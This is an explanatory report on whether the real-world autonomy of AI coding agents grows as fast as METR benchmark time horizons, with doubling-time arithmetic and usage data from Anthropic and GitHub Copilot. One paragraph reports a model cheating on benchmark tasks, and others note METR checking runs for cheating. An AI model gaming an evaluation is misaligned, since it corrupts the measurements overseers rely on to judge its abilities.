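# Does the autonomy of deployed AI agents grow as fast as benchmark time horizons?

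## What it would mean for use to keep pace with capability

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to run code, edit files, search the web or send messages, whereas a plain chatbot only answers in text. Most current agents combine a large language model, which reads and produces text, with ordinary software that carries out the actions the model requests. Software engineers were the first to use agents at scale. Researchers measure agents' progress mainly with tests in which an agent works alone on a fixed task. In these tests, the length of the software tasks that agents can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019.

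Benchmark time horizons measure capability, meaning what an agent can do when nobody intervenes. In ordinary use, a person picks the task, may have to approve each step, and can stop the work. Some companies that sell agents publish figures from their usage records, which give some idea of how much independence people allow. Capability and use can both grow, but at different rates. The difference matters to anyone who uses benchmark trends to predict how quickly agents will take over work or how soon people will stop supervising them closely.

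### A short coding session

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's coding agent Codex works by following one small job. A user asks for an architecture diagram in the README, the file that introduces a software project to its readers. Codex combines this request with standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the user's computer, and sends everything to the model. The model first returns a request to run a command that prints the README. Codex runs the command, adds the output to the text so far and queries the model again. This can repeat, for example to write the diagram into the file, until the model returns a message telling the user that the diagram is in place. When the user replies that something is missing from the diagram, the loop starts again with the whole history attached.

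Each action the agent takes through software, such as printing the file, is a tool call. A turn is the agent's work from a human message until it next stops, so the user's complaint about the bike shed starts a second turn. A turn can end when the agent finishes the job, when it asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. According to Bolin, an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one turn.

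An observer could count the tool calls in each turn of this session or time each turn. They could also note whether the user handed over the whole job or worked through it with the agent, and estimate how long a competent person would have needed without AI. Any of these observations becomes a deployment signal, a measure of agent independence in real use, when repeated over time.

### Autonomy in use

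*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and treats it as a decision separate from capability. An agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy even if it is very capable, while a weak agent can have high autonomy on a simple, well-defined job. The paper defines five levels by the user's role, which is operator at the lowest level, then collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer.

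A designer only partly determines how autonomously an agent works once people start using it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, shaped by the model, the user and the product together. The model can limit its own autonomy by stopping to ask when a request is unclear. Product settings also matter. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requires the user to approve each action unless the user turns on auto-approve. A company could raise measured autonomy overnight by changing such a default, without releasing a new model.

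An agent's autonomy may depend a lot on who uses it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers to rate how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 kinds of work, on a scale from close supervision to independent work. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, and differences between kinds of work for only 2.1%. The ratings are self-reported and most of the variation is unexplained, but the result suggests that average autonomy can shift just because different people start using agents.

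Employers also limit how much autonomy agents have. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, set out a framework for the oil company ExxonMobil that rates what an agent can do on one scale and what the company authorises it to do on another. An agent's capability sets the upper bound on its permitted autonomy. Below that bound, the level depends on risk, whether someone can reverse the agent's actions, and who is accountable for them. In their worked case, a data engineering agent with a high capability rating received a lower level of permitted autonomy. The bound limits the level of use but does not determine how fast it grows. If use starts far below the bound, it can grow faster than capability for a long time, or stay flat while the bound rises.

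*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) finds no standardised way to measure degrees of autonomy. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of definitions and metrics, most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which cannot measure how much involvement an agent requests from its user. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, by Stein, Cihon and colleagues, proposes scoring the code that runs an agent for its impact and for the oversight it allows. The score would help to compare products, but it would not reflect changes in users' habits if the code stayed the same.

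The available signals can also move in opposite directions. A developer might spend 40 minutes on a job with an agent and approve every command, then a year later turn on auto-approve and have a faster model finish the same job in ten minutes. The agent's running time, measured by the clock, would have fallen by three quarters even though it was working with less supervision. Anthropic calls the duration of a turn an imperfect proxy for this reason. Faster models and subagents (helper agents that work in parallel) shorten turns, while more ambitious tasks lengthen them, and the records show only the net result.

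### Doubling times and slopes

A quantity that grows at a constant percentage rate takes the same time to double at any size. If it doubles every T months, then after t months it has grown by a factor of 2^(t/T). Setting that factor equal to the ratio of a later reading x₁ to an earlier reading x₀ gives the doubling time:

T = t / log₂(x₁/x₀)

Suppose the average number of tool calls per turn rises from 10 to 40 in a year. The ratio is 4 and its base-2 logarithm is 2, so the doubling time is 12 months divided by 2, or six months. If the average rises from 10 to 15 instead, the logarithm is about 0.58 and the doubling time is nearly 21 months. The common shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate doesn't work for growth as fast as in the first example. A quantity that doubles every six months grows by 300% a year, but the shortcut gives a doubling time of less than three months.

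The formula needs a quantity with a true zero. Autonomy ratings do not have one, so an agent rated 8 out of 10 for autonomy is not twice as autonomous as an agent rated 4.

Growth rates are easiest to compare on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Uneven development on a global scale* explains that a straight line on such a chart means a constant growth rate and a steeper line means faster growth, while the line's height shows only the level. For agents, equal slopes mean that use and capability grow at the same rate. The two lines diverge if the capability line is steeper and converge if the usage line is steeper.

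The usual measure of capability is the time horizon. METR, a research organisation that tests agents, defines it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the task length at which a fitted curve predicts an agent has a given chance of success, usually 50%. Task length is the time a human expert needs. The table below uses invented numbers to compare a time horizon that doubles every period with two possible paths for the length of the typical task people give agents, both in minutes of human work.

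| Period | Time horizon | Use, doubling | Gap | Use, tripling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 6 | 54 | 6 | 54 |
| 1 | 120 | 12 | 108 | 18 | 102 |
| 2 | 240 | 24 | 216 | 54 | 186 |
| 3 | 480 | 48 | 432 | 162 | 318 |
| 4 | 960 | 96 | 864 | 486 | 474 |
| 5 | 1,920 | 192 | 1,728 | 1,458 | 462 |

On the doubling path, use keeps pace with capability because the time horizon stays ten times as long as the typical task. The difference between the two still grows from 54 minutes to almost 29 hours, so a widening gap is not evidence that use is growing more slowly than capability. On the tripling path, use grows faster than capability from the start, but the gap still widens for four periods before it begins to shrink.

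Economists see the same pattern when they compare rich and poor countries. Kant (2018), in *Income Convergence and the Catch-up Index*, distinguishes relative convergence, a fall in the ratio of two incomes, from absolute convergence, a fall in the difference between them. He shows that absolute convergence requires relative convergence but does not follow from it. "Converging" and "diverging" have the relative meaning here because the question is about growth rates. Kant also derives the time to full equality, which depends on the starting ratio and the difference in growth rates. In the table, the tripling path starts at a ratio of 10 and cuts it by a factor of 1.5 each period, so it would reach the time horizon after log(10)/log(1.5), or about 5.7 periods. The time horizon is not a hard limit on use, since people can give agents tasks at which they usually fail, but fast convergence would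 probably slow as the two lines approach each other.

### Shares, percentiles and short series

Some deployment signals are shares, such as the percentage of conversations in which users hand over a whole task. A share cannot exceed 100%, so a share of 30% can double only once, and its growth may appear to slow only because it is nearing that limit. Comparing odds avoids this problem because odds have no upper limit. For a share p, the odds are p/(1−p), the number of cases that fit the description for each case that does not. A share of 50% has odds of 1, and a share of 80% has odds of 4.

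The doubling time of a share can differ greatly from the doubling time of its odds. If a share rises from 40% to 60% in a year, the share has a doubling time of about 20 months. Its odds rise from 0.67 to 1.5, a factor of 2.25, which gives a doubling time of about ten months. A rise from 80% to 90% also multiplies the odds by 2.25, although the share rises by only 10 percentage points. For very small shares, the two methods nearly agree. Odds allow a share to be compared with an unbounded quantity such as task length, but treating a doubling of one as equal progress to a doubling of the other is only a convention.

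Other signals depend on which users one looks at. The median describes a typical case, while only one observation in a thousand exceeds the 99.9th percentile. The two can grow at different rates. When a product attracts many newcomers who make short, cautious requests, the median may stay the same while experienced users attempt increasingly long jobs. Anthropic offers this explanation for why the median turn length in Claude Code stayed stable during months when the longest turns grew longer.

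New users can also distort the extreme percentile. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 turns, or one in 500, last more than 40 minutes. The 99.9th percentile is then above 40 minutes. If newcomers add 20,000 short turns, the same 20 long turns become one in 1,500, and the 99.9th percentile drops to 40 minutes or less, even though the original users have changed nothing. Neither the median nor the extreme percentile is right for every purpose. The median describes what most people do, while the extreme percentile is more comparable to a benchmark record because it describes the most ambitious use.

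Two readings are enough to calculate a doubling time but not to show whether growth is exponential, because an exponential curve and a straight line can both pass through any two positive points. If a signal rises from 10 to 20 in six months, exponential growth would take it to 40 after another six and linear growth to 30, so at least a third reading is needed to begin telling them apart. CORE Econ gives the example of China, where income per person in 1960 and 2010 implies an average growth rate of 4.52% a year and a doubling about every 15 and a half years, but the first doubling took 22 years and the next took 13.

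Measurement error adds to the difficulty when readings are close together. A rise from 10 to 12 over three months implies a doubling time of about 11 months. If the second reading should have been 11, the doubling time is 22 months, and if it should have been 13, it is 8. Benchmark trends are easier to estimate. METR fitted several curves to data on models released from early 2019 to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But that fit doesn't show where growth might level off, because the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential.

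### Human-only time and running time

METR (2026) describes a time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. It is measured in the time a competent person would need without AI, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can work alone for two hours. Usage records often give the agent's running time instead. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions, so a job that takes a person two hours might take an agent 20 minutes. The shorter running time does not mean that the agent did less work. Anthropic mentions METR's estimate beside its own turn durations and warns that the two are not directly comparable.

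Growth rates carry no such unit, since a doubling is a doubling in minutes of either kind. They still need an adjustment if agents become faster over time. Running time equals human-only time divided by the agent's speed relative to a person, so the rates subtract:

1/T(running) = 1/T(human-only) − 1/T(speed)

If the human-only time of delegated tasks doubles every six months and the agents' relative speed doubles every twelve, running time doubles only every twelve months. Someone who measured only running time would conclude that delegation was growing at half its true rate.

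## Benchmark evidence: how fast time horizons double

### From timed tasks to a trend line

METR times people on a set of tasks, then has AI agents attempt each task many times. The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), used 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours, and RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems of eight hours each. The other 66 were single steps lasting 1 to 30 seconds, short enough to test the weak models of 2019. One of these is to identify which of four files is a shell script, and it takes a person three seconds. Among the longer tasks, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

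Professionals with an average of about five years' experience made more than 800 attempts at these tasks, lasting 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which gives one very slow person less weight than an ordinary average would. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the time themselves. The people METR hires have no background in the project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. When Kwa and colleagues tested people on real jobs from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

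Each agent in the original study attempted each task about eight times, and METR now uses six runs. A run counts as a success or a failure, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% to near 0% as tasks get longer:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply p falls as t increases. h is the 50% time horizon, because p equals one half when t equals h.

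Suppose the fitted curve gives an invented agent a 77% chance of success on 30-minute tasks and a 35% chance on four-hour tasks. The log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of the odds) fall from 1.2 to −0.6, a drop of 1.8. Four hours is three doublings of 30 minutes, so the log-odds fall by 0.6 per doubling. A 50% chance corresponds to log-odds of zero, which the curve reaches two doublings above 30 minutes, so the agent's 50% time horizon is two hours. An 80% chance corresponds to log-odds of 1.39, about 2.3 doublings below two hours, so the 80% horizon is about 24 minutes.

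A model can reliably complete some tasks near its 50% horizon and reliably fail others. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first tested it. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days compared with every 207.

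METR estimates the growth rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each horizon against release date, using the models that were at the frontier when they came out. Errors in the horizons tend to be shared across models. If the suite contains unusually hard tasks, for example, every model's horizon comes out too short by a similar factor, which lowers the line without changing its slope. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope than in any single horizon. METR's published estimates for OpenAI's o3 have ranged from 78 to 121 minutes.

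### Seven months and four months

In the 2025 study, GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, released in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes, a 3,300-fold increase or between 11 and 12 doublings. The fitted doubling time was 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days), the source of the widely quoted "seven months". Growth already appeared to be speeding up, since o3's horizon was further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain, and a fit to 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days.

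In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a revised suite of 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The table gives the doubling times in days, with 95% intervals where METR published them. The last column converts the new figures into growth per year.

| Models in the fit | Old suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year under 1.1 |
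|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 195.8 (162–223) | 196.5 | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 165.3 (129–211) | 130.8 (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| From 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 | 17-fold |

The full-period fit gives a doubling time that METR rounds to seven months. It includes GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, for which METR carried over the old estimates, so it averages their slower growth with the faster growth since. Fitting only the models from 2023 onward gives 130.8 days, or about four months. Both figures are correct for their periods, but the usage records begin in 2025, so the recent rate is the better comparison. Using seven months would make it too easy to conclude that the autonomy of deployed agents is keeping pace. The two figures are mixed up in some news coverage. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), for example, gives four months as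 the finding of the original plot.

The recent growth rate depends partly on which tasks are in the suite. With the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. These changes make the trend steeper because they lower early estimates and raise later ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and the two suites' intervals for the growth rate since 2023 overlap. Growth since 2023 is faster than the long-run rate under both suites, so the revision did not create the acceleration.

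The scale may exaggerate some of the recent growth in time horizons. METR assumed that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, instead fitted a flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AIs, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon was about 3.5 minutes in 2023, and GPT-4o's was still about 6 minutes in 2024. By February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's had reached an hour. This easy stretch probably affects the 88.6-day doubling time for models since 2024 the most, so treating that figure as the underlying rate would be risky.

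Errors in the human times seem to matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in each task's human time. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks. If it did, that could change the slope of the trend, because it would shorten the measured times of the tasks that distinguish the newest models.

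### The shortage of long tasks

Locating the 50% point on a logistic curve requires failures as well as successes. When an agent succeeds at most of the suite, the curve crosses 50% among the longest tasks. The suite has few of these, so the result on one or two can move the horizon by hours. Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which cut the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had human completion times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

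METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new suite as nearly saturated. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The dataset had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Cotra noted that the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The table compares this estimate with earlier ones from Time Horizon 1.1.

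| Model | Release | 50% horizon, hours | 95% interval, hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 | 0.5–1.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 | 1.2–3.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 | 2.0–8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 | 2.8–12.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 | 5.3–66 |

The horizon grew twelvefold from the first row to the last, in a little under a year, which implies a doubling about every 97 days. All of this growth occurred above the easy range of 2 to 30 minutes, so the fast pace continued beyond that range. But the interval for Opus 4.6 alone is consistent with a doubling time anywhere from 57 to 144 days. METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting on 3 March 2026, so the last reading may not be strictly comparable with the others.

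On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its list of time horizons and said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. By August METR had not published horizons for several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. METR warns against assuming that its list includes all of the most capable models, and the trend line has a gap wherever a record-setting model is missing.

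In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks, so its time horizon depends on how those runs are counted. Metavert gives METR's three results: about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, about 71 hours if those runs are excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considered none of them robust. Compared with Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, the first result implies no growth, the second a doubling about every 55 days, and the third a doubling about every month.

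A shortage of long tasks affects short trends far more than long ones. Suppose the true doubling time is 131 days, but METR's estimated human times for the longest tasks are half what they should be, which makes the newest model's horizon one doubling too low. Comparing it with a model from three years earlier would show 7.4 doublings instead of 8.4, for an apparent doubling time of about 149 days. Comparing it with a model from six months earlier would show 0.4 doublings instead of 1.4, for an apparent doubling time of about 15 months. Overestimated task times would make growth look too fast in the same way.

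On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks far longer than those in the earlier suite, as well as more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

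This is about 110 days, between the 131 days that Time Horizon 1.1 gave for models since 2023 and the 89 days it gave for models since 2024. The new figure therefore supports continued growth at the fast pace but doesn't show that growth has sped up further. Faisal adds that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. The longer tasks make it possible to measure longer time horizons, but the measured growth rate now depends more on how well researchers can guess the length of tasks that nobody has timed.

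The new suite also includes work that software cannot score. METR asked models to design evaluations that its own researchers could use, and staff judged none of the results useful. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, with a rating of "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier was clearly below it. There are too few tasks of this kind to calculate a doubling time. The 3.6-month doubling time applies to tasks with checkable answers, and progress on tasks that require judgement could be slower or faster.

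### Whether the faster pace will last

Much of the disagreement concerns reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward for success. It works especially well in coding and mathematics because software can check the answers. AI companies greatly increased the computing power they used for it in 2024 and 2025.

The forum post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that the expansion of reinforcement learning may have caused a temporary acceleration. Reinforcement learning began as a small part of training, so companies could expand it much faster than their total computing budgets. Once it uses about as much computing power as pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, it can grow only as fast as the total budget. Time horizons would then have made a one-time gain, equal to less than a year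 of progress at the long-run rate, and would go back to growing at that rate. Another forum post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, also predicts that growth will slow again, in 2026 or 2027. It estimates that horizons now grow about tenfold a year (doubling every 110 days), compared with about threefold (doubling every 230 days) before 2024.

The effect of reinforcement learning looked modest at first. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that time horizons were doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. He had thought large increases in reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by then, but he saw no very large jumps.

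Forecasts then began to prove too low. On 14 January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. After the February measurement of Opus 4.6, she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks in December. The time horizon of a working week reported in November is about 40 hours, which matches her original 80th percentile.

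These results are evidence against an early return to the old pace, but they don't refute the argument about reinforcement learning. The predicted slowdown could still come in 2027, and a change in the last few months would barely affect a doubling time fitted over several years.

Progress may also accelerate further, since AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic that found capabilities advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's contribution to research and saw no bottleneck that would stop it. The comparison uses a general capabilities index that combines many benchmarks, so it does not translate directly into a doubling time. It is also hard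 for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) objects to applying the trend to real work at all. He compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published for research tasks inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations from June to October 2026, so the gap is not a constant ratio that would leave the growth rate unchanged. The growth comparison covers only four months at one company, and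 he infers the benchmark horizons from the same kind of general index instead of measuring them, but it is still a reason to doubt that the benchmark growth rate holds for messier work. Kwa and colleagues had found similar growth on the tidier and messier tasks in their suite, but all of those tasks could be scored automatically.

If the fast pace lasts, the horizon would reach one month of work earlier than forecast. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that it would pass one month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, it needs about two more doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, it would pass 167 hours around the middle of 2027. Even at the long-run rate of one doubling every 196.5 days, it would do so around the end of 2027, because the horizon is already well above the original trend line.

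### The pace during the periods that usage data cover

Growth in benchmark time horizons and in the autonomy of deployed agents should be compared over the same months, but new benchmark records are too infrequent to give a dependable growth rate for every period. From February to August 2025, three models set records: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and GPT-5. The increase from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 implies a doubling every 89 days under Time Horizon 1.1 and every 126 days under the old suite. Together with ryan_greenblatt's figure of 135 days, these results give a rough but usable range of three to four and a half months for the doubling time.

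GPT-5 had the longest time horizon at the start of September 2025, so it is the natural starting point for measuring growth through January 2026. The increase from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November implies a doubling every 188 days under the new suite but every 102 days under the old one. Measuring instead to GPT-5.2, which was released in December with a horizon of about 6.6 hours, gives a doubling time of about 143 days. The uncertainty intervals for all these models overlap heavily, so we can't tell from two new records whether growth slowed that autumn.

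The first half of 2026 has one usable new record, Claude Opus 4.6. Its time horizon was 12 hours, up from roughly five hours for Opus 4.5 two and a half months earlier, which suggests a doubling every two months. But that comparison only covers the period up to early February, and later measurements are either above the reliable range or depend on how METR treats cheating.

Where the short-period rate is missing or too uncertain, the best substitute is the rate for models since 2023, a doubling every 131 days. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of about 2.6 in six months, compared with 1.9 at the long-run rate and 4.2 at the rate since 2024.

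| Period | New records with usable readings | Implied doubling time | Enough to fit a rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to August 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 | 3 to 4.5 months | Barely |
| September 2025 to January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | 3.5 to 6 months, depending on suite and endpoint | No; use about 4 months |
| January to June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | None that is reliable | No; use about 4 months |

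## Counts of agent actions between human inputs

The most direct way to measure an agent's independence is to count its actions between human inputs. Anthropic published such counts for its own staff in February and August 2025. Over that period, benchmark time horizons doubled about every three to four and a half months.

### Longer runs of tool calls at Anthropic

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports an automated analysis of 200,000 transcripts of employees' work with Claude Code. The longest run of tool calls without human intervention in each transcript rose from an average of 9.8 calls in February to 21.2 in August. Over the same period, the average number of human messages per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

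The researchers also estimated each task's complexity on a scale from 1 (basic edits) to 5 (work that takes an expert weeks or months). The average rose from 3.2, typical of fixing a failed Python import, to 3.8, typical of building a caching system. Like an autonomy rating, this score has no doubling time, but its rise is some evidence that the agent was doing harder tasks, not just taking more steps on tasks of the same difficulty.

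An increase from 9.8 to 21.2 over six months is a factor of 2.16, which gives a doubling time of about 5.4 months. Time horizons grew by a factor of 2.5 to 4 in the same period, so the longest runs grew more slowly than benchmark capability. They would have appeared to grow faster if compared with the long-run doubling time of seven months for time horizons.

With so many transcripts, sampling error is probably small. Uncertainty about the dates matters more, because each reading could come from any part of its month. The doubling time would be 4.5 months, at the edge of the benchmark range, if the readings were five months apart, and 6.3 months if they were seven months apart.

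Part of the growth comes from people sending fewer messages. Thirty tool calls spread over six messages make an average run of five calls, and the same thirty spread over four messages make an average run of 7.5. If the longest run grows in proportion to the average run, then as a rough estimate, the drop in human turns accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and the remaining factor of 1.4 would come from more tool calls in each transcript.

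### Fewer interventions by December

In its 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic reported internal data showing that the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. This decline implies a halving time of about 5.6 months.

| Signal among Anthropic staff | Period | Change | Implied rate | Doubling time of time horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
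| Longest run of tool calls | February to August 2025 | 9.8 to 21.2 | Doubles every 5.4 months | 3 to 4.5 months |
| Human turns per transcript | February to August 2025 | 6.2 to 4.1 | Halves every 10 months | 3 to 4.5 months |
| Interventions per session | August to December 2025 | 5.4 to 3.3 | Halves every 5.6 months | 3.5 to 6 months |

The figures of 5.4 and 5.6 months describe different quantities, so their closeness doesn't show one steady trend. The two studies also disagree about August, when one reports 4.1 human turns per transcript and the other 5.4 interventions per session. They evidently counted different things or sampled different sessions, so 6.2, 4.1 and 3.3 don't form a single series.

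Halving the interventions in a session less than doubles the average stretch of uninterrupted work, because a session with five interventions has six stretches. If the opening request does not count as an intervention, the average session went from about 6.4 stretches to 4.3. If the amount of work per session stayed constant, the average stretch grew by a factor of 1.5, a doubling every seven months. For the average stretch to keep up with time horizons, which have recently doubled every 131 days, the work per session would also have had to grow by nearly 30% in four months. That is close to the growth in tool calls per transcript estimated above for February to August. The average stretch could therefore have kept pace, but neither study measured the total work in a session.

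A fall in interventions can also mean that people are giving up. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) covers 7,581 pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) that GitHub's Copilot agent wrote between August and November 2025. Developers sent the agent no further instructions on 58% of them. They never merged 38% of these into the project, compared with 22% of those where they did step in. At Anthropic, abandonment is a less likely explanation, because Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled while interventions fell, though Claude itself judged both the tasks' difficulty and their success.

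### Two readings and a changing mix of work

Each of these signals has only two data points, so the growth may not have been exponential. The rise from 9.8 to 21.2 could even have come in one jump, for example after a new model or product change.

Anthropic's employees are unusual users, with early access to new tools and a stake in making them work. Anthropic cautions that its findings probably do not generalise to other organisations. Long runs also do not mean the staff stopped checking the results. In a survey that accompanied the transcript study, more than half of the engineers said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20% of their work.

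The kind of work also changed. The share of transcripts that involved building new features rose from 14.3% to 36.9%, and the share that involved design or planning from 1.0% to 9.9%. Feature work probably takes more steps than answering a question about existing code, so the average run could have grown longer even if the agent handled each kind of task as before.

The change in mix probably explains only part of the increase. To explain all of it, the longest run would have to average about 53 calls in feature sessions and fewer than 3 in all other sessions throughout the period, which is hard to believe. If feature sessions had runs three times as long as the others, the change in mix would have raised the overall average from 9.8 to about 13.2. The remaining growth, from 13.2 to 21.2, implies a doubling time of nearly nine months.

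Whether to adjust for the mix of work depends on why it changed. If people gave Claude Code more features to build because it had become good at building them, the change is part of the growth in autonomy and the 5.4-month figure needs no adjustment. Anthropic also says teams may simply have adopted the tool for different kinds of work, in which case the slower, adjusted figure is more accurate.

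### What counts as one action

The amount of work in a tool call varies. An agent can rename a function in ten files with ten edits or with a single command. In the experiments in *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026), the number of calls that coding agents made differed substantially depending on the tools they had. Agents can also hand work to subagents. In *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of coding sessions, Claude Code delegated at least one task to a subagent in 48% of sessions. If a researcher counts only the call that launches the subagent, a large piece of work appears as one action.

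Even a modest change in how agents use tools would alter the comparison with benchmarks. If Claude Code needed a quarter fewer calls to do the same job in August 2025 than in February, the amount of work in its longest runs would have grown by a factor of 2.9, doubling every 3.9 months, as fast as time horizons. If it needed a quarter more calls, perhaps because it had started to test its work more thoroughly, the amount of work would have grown by a factor of 1.7, doubling every 7.6 months. Anthropic did not publish the number of calls per job, so we cannot tell from its figures which case is closer to the truth.

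Human inputs can also be miscounted. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) warns that when one agent starts another, its message can look like one a person typed. Counting such messages as human inputs would make agents appear less independent than they were, and the error would grow as more people use agents to manage other agents. The error may be small so far, since a check of 100 supposedly human messages from METR's most advanced user found no obvious mistakes.

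### Ten actions per prompt in public use

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers a much broader group of about 235,000 people, who ran about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, but in about 2% of sessions the average was above 100.

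The researchers also used a classifier to estimate who made the decisions in each session. It listed the meaningful decisions, sorted them into planning and execution, and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions include what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished, while execution decisions include which files to change and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions but 20% of the execution decisions.

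Claude took about eight actions per turn where users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 where Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. The count therefore only doubled between close direction and nearly free rein. If the same holds over time, giving Claude more of the decisions could not keep actions per prompt growing exponentially for long, and most further growth would have to come from longer jobs.

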